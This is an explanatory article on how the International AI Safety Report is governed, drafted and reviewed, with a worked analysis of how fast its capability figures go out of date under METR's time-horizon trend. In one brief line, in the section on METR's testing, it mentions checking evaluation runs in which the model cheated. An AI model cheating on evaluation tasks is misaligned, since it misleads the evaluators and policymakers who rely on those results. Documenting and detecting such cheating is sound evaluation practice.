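# Interim updates to the International AI Safety Report: keeping a yearly assessment current

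## What the International AI Safety Report is

The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. Full reports came out in January 2025 and February 2026. In October and November 2025, Bengio's team also published two much shorter documents, called Key Updates, because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up.

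The report is an evidence synthesis, which means its writers gather and weigh existing studies and do no new experiments. Weighing the studies is harder than gathering them. On jobs, for example, the second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect automation to cut employment and wages significantly. It then describes the early data, which show no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A minister can learn from this where the experts disagree and how little data there is to settle the matter, without reading the studies.

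### Why governments asked for it

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the countries attending agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a commitment to cooperate on the risks of "frontier AI", the most capable systems. On the second, they agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. In its chair's statement, the UK government (2023) linked that decision to an "urgent need for a shared international understanding". Explaining the decision to the UK Parliament, ministers said the countries had agreed that future decisions on AI safety needed appropriate evidence for the public to keep trusting them.

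In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government listed 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union as represented at the summit. It said the report's writers would summarise the best existing research, identify where more research was needed, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. They would also "sustain" the shared understanding as capabilities grew, so the assessment was meant to stay current from the start. The government promised a report before the next summit but did not set an interval between editions.

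Three months later the UK government published the project's rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They provided for one report in two iterations, in the second and fourth quarters of 2024, and left anything after that for the organisers to explore. The government said the principles drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the world's governments.

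### The editions so far

The project has changed its name twice, which makes older references confusing. The "State of the Science" report of 2023 became the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024, and took its current title with the first full report.

| Date | Document | Kind | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | First version of a full report | Seoul, May 2024 |
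| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report 2025 | Full report | Paris, February 2025 |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update: capabilities and risks | Key Update | None |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update: safeguards and risk management | Key Update | None |
| 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Full report | New Delhi, February 2026 |

As the last column shows, each full report, and the interim report before them, came out in time for a summit. The diplomatic calendar, rather than the pace of AI research, led to full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The two Key Updates are the only editions without a summit. Bengio justified them in the foreword to the First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) by writing that significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks.

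*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the 2024 interim report as the interim publication of the first report. It was a draft of the whole report and not an early Key Update, although both kinds of publication appeared ahead of a full report and have been called "interim". Seventy-five experts contributed to the draft, which covered capabilities, ways of testing AI systems, risks and technical remedies, much as the finished version would. The UK government said at the time that the final version would include evidence from industry, civil society and a wide range of AI researchers. Once that version appeared in January 2025, with 96 experts and new material on topics such as open-weight models (models that anyone can download), there was little reason to consult the interim report except as history.

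A Key Update builds on a full report and covers selected developments since that report was published, so a reader needs both. For example, the Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) describes four layers of defence against harm from AI but leaves the fourth, society's ability to absorb and recover from damage, to the 2026 full report. The updates also had smaller writing teams, with 18 named writers besides the Chair for the First and 13 for the Second, compared with over 30 for the 2026 full report.

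### Who does what

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair, Bengio, has final authority over the report's scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, including the final wording. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same arrangement for 2026, in which the Chair has ultimate responsibility and the writing team he leads has full discretion over the content.

Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the team of writers that drafted the two Key Updates and the 2026 full report. Most of the other writers work at universities, research institutes and think tanks. Senior advisers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, comment on the text, as do companies and civil society organisations.

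Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one person, as do the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The nominees' backgrounds vary. In 2025 China nominated a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan a Sony executive and the United States a Department of Commerce official. Panel members comment on drafts and advise the Chair, and they are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. Under the 2024 rules, the Chair can settle any point on which the panel fails to agree, and members who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The interim report has a section for such objections, titled "Differing views".

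The secretariat runs the project. Its staff recruit writers, convene the panel, collate its comments and coordinate the edits that follow. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal where Bengio is scientific adviser. When the first full report came out, the UK government said it would provide the secretariat until the parties agreed on a long-term international home. A year later, the same two institutes were still doing the work.

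The UK government commissioned the report and supplies part of its staff, and the Crown owns the copyright. However, Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that the government had agreed that the scientists would be completely independent, and the rules support him, since they give no government a veto. The drawback is that much depends on one person's judgement.

The ban on policy recommendations has been in place since 2023. The writers instead set out evidence, gaps in the evidence and the difficulties that policymakers face. Choosing which risks to cover still requires judgement. The 2025 full report dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026 the team dropped these as separate topics and narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, partly to complement the UN's scientific panel on AI. That panel's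 first report informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The evidence dilemma and some working terms

Bengio and his colleagues say their readers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

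Biological weapons are the clearest example. In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. Nobody had shown that the models did provide such help, but waiting for proof might have meant waiting until an attack occurred. It also remains hard to judge how much a would-be attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill.

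The dilemma is also the best argument for updating the report between editions. Governments wait for evidence partly because research takes time, and partly because someone must then assess the finished studies and pass that assessment on. Faster reporting can shorten only the second delay.

Much of the evidence on capabilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has more than 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote in over 100 subjects. Bengio and colleagues note in the First Key Update that models from early 2024 answered less than 5% of them correctly and that the best models of August 2025 managed about 26%. Scores rose more than fivefold in about a year and a half, so a benchmark score in a yearly report can be badly out of date before the next edition appears. High scores also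 overstate what a system can do at work, since real tasks are messier than test questions and some of the questions may have been in the model's training data.

Many of the studies behind such figures are preprints, research papers released before formal peer review. The paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, for example, appeared as a preprint in January 2025. The 2024 rules explicitly allow sources that haven't been peer reviewed, because the field moves fast, but they require the writers to cite only high-quality ones. Relying heavily on preprints would look careless in a synthesis in most sciences, but without them this report would miss much of the newest work. The writers therefore have to do some of the checking that a journal's reviewers would otherwise have done.

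Each report has a cut-off date, after which no new evidence goes in. For the first full report it was 5 December 2024, almost eight weeks before publication. In those weeks OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3, which scored far higher than any earlier model on several of the hardest benchmarks. The results came too late for the chapters, so Bengio described them in a separate note at the front and asked readers to keep them in mind when reading the risk assessments. The 2026 full report draws on evidence from before December 2025 and appeared on 3 February 2026.

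### The United States and the 2026 report

The United States supported the project from the Bletchley summit onwards, and an official from its Department of Commerce sat on the panel for both the interim report and the first full report. The UK government's panel list, updated on 4 July 2025, still included an American nominee, a deputy general counsel at the same department. Both Key Updates that autumn gave the number of countries on the panel as 30.

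The abstract of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to nominees from 29 nations, and the United States is the only country from the 2025 list that is missing. The phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", which appears throughout the 2026 edition, is still correct because it includes the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio confirmed at publication that the United States had declined to back the report. He said American officials commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

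It is unclear why they refused, and the Department of Commerce did not answer press questions about it. The officials may have objected to something in the text, or the refusal may be part of a wider retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization only weeks before. Vice President JD Vance showed the administration's general attitude at the Paris summit in February 2025, when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI (Axios, 2025), but his speech is weak evidence about this decision. Five months later the United States still had a nominee on the panel, and its officials went on to comment on drafts, which suggests that the government had not yet decided to leave.

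The refusal did not delay the report, since publication never depended on any one government's consent. The practical loss is more likely to be in Washington. Panel members are supposed to take the findings back to their governments, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, no longer has a member on the panel.

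## How a full report is drafted and reviewed

The 2026 full report took about a year to make, from the start of planning in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, to publication on 3 February 2026. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, said in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) that 33 writers worked on it under Bengio and hundreds of people reviewed it.

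The UK government published the project's principles and procedures in February 2024. These rules formally cover only the first report and its interim version, and they call for a review and an update before any later edition. There is little sign that this happened. By July 2025, with the second report under way, the government had logged only one change to its page on the rules, a new list of panel members. The 2026 report describes much the same process, so the 2024 rules are probably still a fair guide.

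Accounts differ on who set the procedures. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that the UK had set them unilaterally. The UK government (2025) described them as agreed by the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel. Both accounts could be true if the government wrote the procedures and the panel then accepted them.

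| Step | What goes in | Who can ask for changes | Who decides | Timing, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and scope | Consultation, experience of the last edition | Panel, secretariat | Chair | February to July 2025 |
| Section drafts | Published research | Outside specialists | Writers and their leads | Probably from July 2025 |
| Consolidated draft | All the sections | Panel, Senior Advisers, companies, civil society | Writing team, then Chair | Between July and publication |
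| Near-final draft | The revised text | Panel | Chair, with dissent noted | Between July and publication |
| Copy-editing and release | Final text, forewords | Editors, on form | Chair | Published 3 February 2026 |

### Planning, scope and writers

Bengio appointed Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 report, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, as advisers for the planning phase. In July they became consultants to the report team, which suggests that the new lead writers took over around then.

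Planning takes five months, which is long for a field that can change within weeks, but the decisions made then are the hardest to reverse. If the Chair adds a topic in October, somebody has to find a writer, survey the research and get the new section reviewed while everyone else is revising.

The first of these decisions is the scope, which the Chair sets. For the interim report, the panel helped to shape it before there was a draft. For 2026, Bengio writes that he narrowed it to emerging risks after "extensive consultation", without saying whom he consulted. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who led the section on technical safeguards, said on the podcast that the writers still had to deal throughout with the lack of a hard line between the most advanced general-purpose systems and everything else. Police use of facial recognition is outside the report's focus, for example, but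 a general-purpose model that handles images can raise some of the same concerns.

Next, the Chair appoints the writers. The 2026 team had two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 others. Thirteen of the 33 had also written for the 2025 report. The writers' contracts are with Mila, and Clare said that the staff at the UK AI Security Institute are responsible only for delivering the report. This gives the writers some distance from the government that commissioned their work.

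Governments choose their panel members in a separate process. The rules call for a review of the panel after each summit, and nominations can arrive late. On the UK government's list of 4 July 2025, Australia's seat was still "Awaiting nomination". A vacancy doesn't stop the planning, but a member who joins after July has presumably missed most of the discussion of scope.

### From separate sections to one draft

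Writers draft the sections separately, according to their expertise. A lead writer depends on these specialists. When Clare talked about trends in cyberattacks, he pointed out that the colleague responsible for that section wasn't there to explain it.

A full report draws on published research, including preprints. Under the rules, writers must acknowledge the limits of the evidence, state where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. For example, Clare said that statistics on how much money people lose to AI-generated scams are rare, so the writers had to rely on media coverage of incidents and occasional reports from AI companies. The 2026 executive summary therefore describes the harm as well documented but the data on its prevalence and severity as limited.

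The rules also call for openness about sources and contributors' interests. In the interim report's reference list, an asterisk marks many of the entries from AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so readers can see when a statement about AI systems relies on work by the companies that sell them.

Judging the quality of a study is harder than labelling it. In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that the next edition should in some cases be more explicit about how compelling a study is, given its methods. He was satisfied with the interim report considering the time available, but this is a fairly large task to postpone in a document meant to weigh evidence.

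The report mostly leaves out unpublished evidence. Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim process had no mechanism for using classified or proprietary data. This restriction matters because AI companies hold much of the latest information about what their systems can do and how people use them. But there is a good reason for it, since readers can't check a result that only the company has seen.

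The writing team chooses outside specialists in particular subjects to read early drafts before the sections are assembled. The 2026 acknowledgements list about 70 informal reviewers, including the economist David Autor and Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data. The writers decide what to change in response to the specialists' advice. They could choose sympathetic reviewers at this stage, but they don't choose all of the later readers.

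Much of this work can run in parallel. An economist can comment on the labour-market section while someone else is still writing about biological weapons. The two lead writers also published both Key Updates, which had a lighter review, during the same autumn. But the consolidated draft needs every section. If one is three weeks late, the panel either waits three weeks for the whole report or reads it without that section.

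### Comments on the whole report

The consolidated draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, companies and civil society organisations. They all comment on the same text, so they can read it at the same time. The draft of the 2026 edition went to 24 Senior Advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations, in addition to the panel.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, and consulted very few civil society organisations. He then invited both groups to submit evidence for the next edition, on the grounds that companies drive most advances in AI and do much of the research on its risks. By January 2025, he listed 14 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI joined them for the 2026 report. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that reviewed the 2025 report, is not on the 2026 list.

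Companies that review the draft have an interest in what it says, so it matters how the writers treat their comments. Bengio and colleagues write that the team incorporates feedback "where appropriate". Casper said the organisers deliberately designed the process so that writers had no obligation to accept comments from industry or governments. In one case, a prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph in the first chapter and failed to get it changed.

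Casper had an incentive to present his own work as independent, and he didn't name the organisation or the paragraph. His story is still specific enough to show that the writers can refuse a powerful reviewer, though not how often they do. The 2024 rules don't require the team to publish reviewers' comments or its replies, so outsiders can see who reviewed the report but not what they changed.

He also said that writers did have to act on feedback from some of the report's own chairs, members and advisers. It is unclear exactly whom he meant, but he probably meant the lead writers and chapter leads, since he had just said that governments could not insist on anything.

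The panel has a more formal role, and should meet at least twice for each report, chaired by Bengio, to give feedback on drafts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues stress that the panel gave only technical feedback, presumably to reassure governments that their nominees' comments don't commit them to a policy.

Revision shouldn't finish until all these comments are in, since two reviewers may want opposite changes to the same sentence. For example, a Senior Adviser may think a risk is overstated while a civil society group thinks it is understated. Under the rules, Bengio settles such disagreements. Pouget and colleagues argue that adding participants makes an assessment slower, and that involving policymakers in the drafting can also dilute its findings. Bengio's final say limits both problems, because he can consider everyone's comments and then decide.

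### Dissent

The panel sees the text once more in near-final form. By this stage, Bengio and the secretariat should have tried to get the members to agree. Members can have any remaining objection noted, but they can't delay publication. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line.

The clearest case is in the interim report of May 2024. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who worked at the public research funder Science Foundation Ireland, thought the report's tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but worried that its language could leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take less notice of it.

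Seoighe also asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, and discuss regulation alongside technical remedies. He called the lack of material on human rights assessments a "significant omission". Such assessments would identify harms before anyone builds or deploys a system.

Bengio printed both views under the heading "Differing views", between his closing note and the glossary, and the report was ready for the Seoul summit that month. Seoighe was still on the panel for the next edition. So one member could object to the tone of the entire report without delaying it or having to resign, and readers could see who had objected and why, which a compromise wording would have hidden. The drawback is that a minister who reads only the executive summary will not see the section.

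It is hard to tell whether the objection changed anything. In a passage on the benefits of AI at the front of the January 2025 report, the experts write that in most applications it helps people and organisations to be more effective. That passage may be a response to Seoighe, though other reviewers could easily have made the same complaint. On human rights, the 2026 report seems to have moved further from what he wanted, since its narrower scope leaves them largely to other assessments.

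Neither full report has a "Differing views" section in its table of contents. Bengio and the panel may have resolved their disagreements, or the remaining ones may have gone into footnotes, which the rules also allow. A footnote may be of little use to a government that doesn't want to back the report at all, such as the United States in 2026. Companies and outside specialists have no right to a footnote.

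### The cut-off date

New studies keep appearing while the report is being drafted and reviewed. If a writer adds one after the reviews, neither the specialists nor the panel will have checked the writer's interpretation of it. The addition may also contradict a later chapter or the executive summary. This is why the team needs a cut-off date for new evidence.

| Edition | Cut-off | Publication | Gap |
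|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 full report | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 55 days |
| 2026 full report | Before December 2025 | 3 February 2026 | At least 65 days |

The gap is only part of the total delay, because many studies are already old when a writer cites them. Finishing the text is a large job. The 2026 report runs to more than 200 pages, including a reference list that starts on page 157. One person helped the secretariat and writers with quality control and citation formatting, and another helped with copy-editing. Ministers also supply forewords. In both years the gap included Christmas and New Year, when reviewers and officials are hard to reach.

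Some of these jobs can overlap. For instance, a minister's office can prepare a foreword while an editor checks references. Copy-editing has to come near the end, though, because editing a paragraph is largely wasted work if a panel member later has it rewritten.

Bengio got around the cut-off for the 2025 report with a note at the front about OpenAI's o3 model. The note also mentions R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, so he must have been working on the note in the month of publication, weeks after the chapters had closed to new evidence. Because the note was a separate comment in his own name, he could add it without reopening the chapters, but he couldn't use it to revise the risk assessments that the news affected.

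### Working backwards from the summit

Under the 2024 rules, the final version of the first report was due at the end of that year. But after the Seoul summit, Bengio wrote on his website that he would present it at the French summit the following February. The summit date seems to have overridden the original schedule. The same thing happened with the second report. In a release carried by the Australian news agency AAP as *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the team promised the report for early 2026, "ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India".

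Tying the report to a summit helps because its intended readers are all in one place and have a reason to read it that week. The host government also gets involved. Ministers from South Korea, France and India each wrote a foreword to the edition published for their country's summit. A week after the 2026 report came out, Clare said he hoped to brief policymakers and civil society groups in India on its findings.

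A summit date is very hard to move, so the team has to plan backwards from it. For a summit in February, the report needs to be out by about the start of the month, with copy-editing in January and the cut-off around the beginning of December. The panel and the other reviewers need the consolidated draft well before that, probably in the autumn, which leaves the summer for writing the sections. The writers need to know the scope by about July, which is when the planning phase for the 2026 edition ended. Only some of these dates are on record, but the order of the steps makes a very different calendar unlikely.

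Hiring more writers would shorten only the drafting, which people can already do in parallel. The panel would still need time to read 200 pages, and the writers would still have to wait for its comments before they could finish revising. Combining more sections by more authors might also take longer.

When time is short, the team has to spend less of it on the content or the review. The team had only the six months between the Bletchley and Seoul summits to produce the interim report, and three had passed before the government published the rules. Bengio acknowledged that the short time had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He named the environment and unequal access to AI as subjects that needed more attention in the next edition.

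The schedule also determines which discoveries a report can include, regardless of their importance. If France had held its summit a month later, with the same gap between cut-off and publication, the o3 results could have gone into the chapters and been reviewed with everything else, but some other result would then have just missed the cut-off.

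## How the delay adds up

A result that just misses the cut-off date has to wait for the next edition, usually about a year away. One that gets in goes out of date too, because weeks pass before publication and months more before a new report replaces the old one. Four delays separate the release of an AI model from the day a minister reads an up-to-date account of it:

1. from the model's release to a study of it
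2. from the study to the report's cut-off date
3. from the cut-off date to publication (L)
4. from publication to the next edition (T)

The organisers have most control over the last two delays, and the dates are on record. If the newest evidence in the report is L months old on publication day and the next edition comes out T months later, that evidence is L + T months old just before the new edition appears. For a reader equally likely to open the report on any day in between, its average age is L + T/2 months.

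For the 2025 full report, L was 55 days, or 1.8 months. The next full report came out 370 days later, so T was about 12.2 months. The age of the evidence therefore ran from 1.8 months to about 14, with an average of 7.9 if readers were spread evenly over that period. Real readers probably weren't. Many must have opened the report around the Paris summit, when it was fresh, but an official who read it in November 2025 got evidence 11 months old.

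The first two delays are harder to put a number on. METR, a nonprofit, tests many leading models, and a full test typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks and adjust the software that gives it tools. Then they launch about 1,000 runs on the real tasks, restart any that break, and check for runs in which the model cheated.

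The wait for a measurement is longer for some models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and METR dates its measurement of R1 to 6 March. OpenAI announced its first o3 results before the 2025 full report came out, but METR had no figure for o3 until 16 April, so the report could not have included one even with no publication delay. METR also skips some models. In May 2026 it had no result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

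The delay between a study and the cut-off can range from a day to most of a year. It is usually short for claims about the best available systems, because only the newest study matters.

### How METR measures the time horizon

A 14-month delay matters more the faster the subject changes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the best-known measure of that speed, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

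METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

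The AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In this equation, p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is log(1), which is zero. So log₂(t) = α/β, and the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

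The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as how long a system can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon may mean far less than two hours of machine work. It also doesn't mean the system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

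The human times are probably a bit long too. METR's contractors started each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and someone who already knew it would be quicker.

### From months to a margin of error

If a quantity doubles every d months, it doubles a/d times in a months. A report whose evidence is a months old therefore understates the quantity by a factor of 2^(a/d).

The First Key Update put the best time horizon at over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. Two hours is 6.7 times 18 minutes, or 2.7 doublings in 12 months, which gives a doubling time d of about 4.4 months. Since the later figure was "over" two hours, d was probably a little lower.

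*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives a second pair of figures, a horizon of about 40 minutes in January 2025 and over two hours in August. That is a threefold increase in seven months, which again makes d about 4.4. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both pairs end at the same point.

With this d, the 2025 full report understated the time horizon by a factor of about 3.5 at its average age and about 9 just before the 2026 edition appeared. If the best systems could do 20-minute tasks at the cut-off, they could do three-hour tasks by then. Averaged over the year, the error is closer to a factor of 4, because it is so much larger in the last few months than in the first few.

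The table compares three schedules. It assumes that every edition, including a Key Update, has the same 55-day gap between cut-off and publication.

| Schedule | Average age | Greatest age | Factor at average age | Factor at greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report a year | 7.9 months | 14.0 months | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| A report every four months | 3.8 months | 5.8 months | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2025 as it happened | 5.3 months | 10.3 months | 2.3 | 5.1 |

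In 2025 the First Key Update came 8.5 months after the full report. Until then, readers were no better off than they would have been without updates, and by then the report's figure was off by a factor of five. The Second Key Update was about safeguards, so it didn't reduce this error. If the team had published the First Key Update halfway between the two full reports, around the end of July, the greatest error would have been a factor of about 3.5. But that would have been too early to include GPT-5, which provided the two-hour figure.

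Publishing more often helps much more than publishing faster. If Bengio's team released a yearly report on the day of its cut-off, the greatest error would fall only from 9.1 to 6.8. With the 55-day delay, the report is already off by a factor of 1.3 when it is published. To keep the error below a factor of two at all times, L + T has to be shorter than d. With an L of 1.8 months, that would require a new edition every 2.6 months.

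Each month of delay before the cut-off also multiplies the error by about 1.17. A two-week test makes little difference to the error, but a two-month wait for testing increases it by more than a third.

Progress comes in jumps, which the formula smooths out. METR measured GPT-5 at 138 minutes in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 122 minutes at the end of September, so the August figure in the First Key Update was still the highest available when the update came out two months later, in October.

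The timing was worse for the 2026 full report. The longest horizon METR had published before December 2025 was 173 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 19 December METR added Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, so when the report was published on 3 February, the best figure was already 1.7 times the one at the cut-off. The formula predicts about 1.4 times. On 20 February, 17 days after publication, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, more than four times the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

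### How firm the doubling time is

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has wide error bars, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs at random, refitting the curve, and measuring how much the estimate changes. The upper end varies most when a model can do nearly every task in the set. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that METR needs some tasks a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest.

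Few of the tasks were hard to begin with. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also affect long time horizons more than short ones. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

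The delay formula needs only the doubling time, which is steadier than the horizons. If METR's human times were all twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between any two would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested this by treating the human times as uncertain. Plausible errors in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

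The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The choice of period matters even more. METR's latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, dates from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the figure from the news site The Information and adds that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

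| METR estimate | Doubling time | Factor after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 4.5 |
| From 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 9.5 |
| From 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 27 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 15 |

The 131-day estimate is very close to the 4.4 months in the worked example. Its error bars run from 107 to 161 days, so the factor after 14 months could be anywhere from 6 to 16. "About nine" is therefore a fair central figure for the 2025 report, but the exact number is uncertain.

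The error is larger for the 2026 full report if horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest estimate. By December 2026 the report's evidence will be at least a year old, so the horizons it gives would be too low by a factor of about ten. The measured horizons are roughly consistent with this. Cotra put the longest at about five hours in January, and the later figure of a working week is about eight times that. The comparison is loose because METR added much longer tasks to its set between the two measurements.

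### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a quantity can keep doubling, but a test score can't exceed 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models went from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% the following summer. Using odds avoids this limit. A model scoring 75% gives three right answers for every wrong one, and a model scoring 85% gives 5.7, so by this measure performance nearly doubled in about eight months. Even the odds stop being informative once most of the remaining wrong answers come from faulty questions.

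Time horizons have no such ceiling, but the same proportional increase may not always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30. Above and below that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The 18-minute figure in the First Key Update falls within that range, which could have made progress look faster than it was. The 40-minute figure in the article by Bengio and colleagues falls outside it and gives the same doubling time, so the distortion is probably small.

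Applying METR's doubling time to everything else in the report would also be a mistake. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the result. Work that depends on judgement is harder to track. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November tests had to design new ways of evaluating AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is progress, but it can't sensibly be expressed as a doubling time.

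Some critics think the time horizon is a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that the systems complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw. He also argues that the gap is growing. If it is, real-world ability doubles more slowly than METR's trend implies, and a yearly report on it goes out of date more slowly too. A constant gap would not affect the delay formula, because old and new figures would be wrong by the same proportion. Naam is probably right that there is a gap, since METR itself cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, but four months of data from one company (OpenAI, June to October) is weak evidence that it is growing.

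Findings at the other extreme hardly change, such as AI's small effect so far on overall employment. If a quantity takes ten years to double, a 14-month-old report understates it by only 8%, less than the uncertainty in most economic data. An interim update on such a topic would mostly repeat the full report.

Some findings involve no quantity, such as whether a company can rule out that its model would help someone build a biological weapon. An answer like that can stay the same for years and then change in a day. For these findings, it makes more sense to ask how long a conclusion usually lasts.

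### How long conclusions last in medicine

Medical researchers have studied how long systematic reviews stay current. These reviews gather all the studies on a treatment by a fixed method. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, looking for the first sign that each needed updating. Each review dealt with a particular drug, device or procedure and used only controlled trials that assigned patients at random or nearly so.

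They counted two kinds of sign. One was a numerical change, where adding new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant or changed the effect size by at least half. The other was a change in what experts wrote, such as a new warning about harm or a different view of how well the treatment worked. They looked for these changes in wording by using criteria listed in Shojania (2007) to compare the original review with later reviews, clinical guidelines, major textbooks and pivotal trials. A trial was pivotal if it was at least three times as large as any before it or appeared in one of five leading journals.

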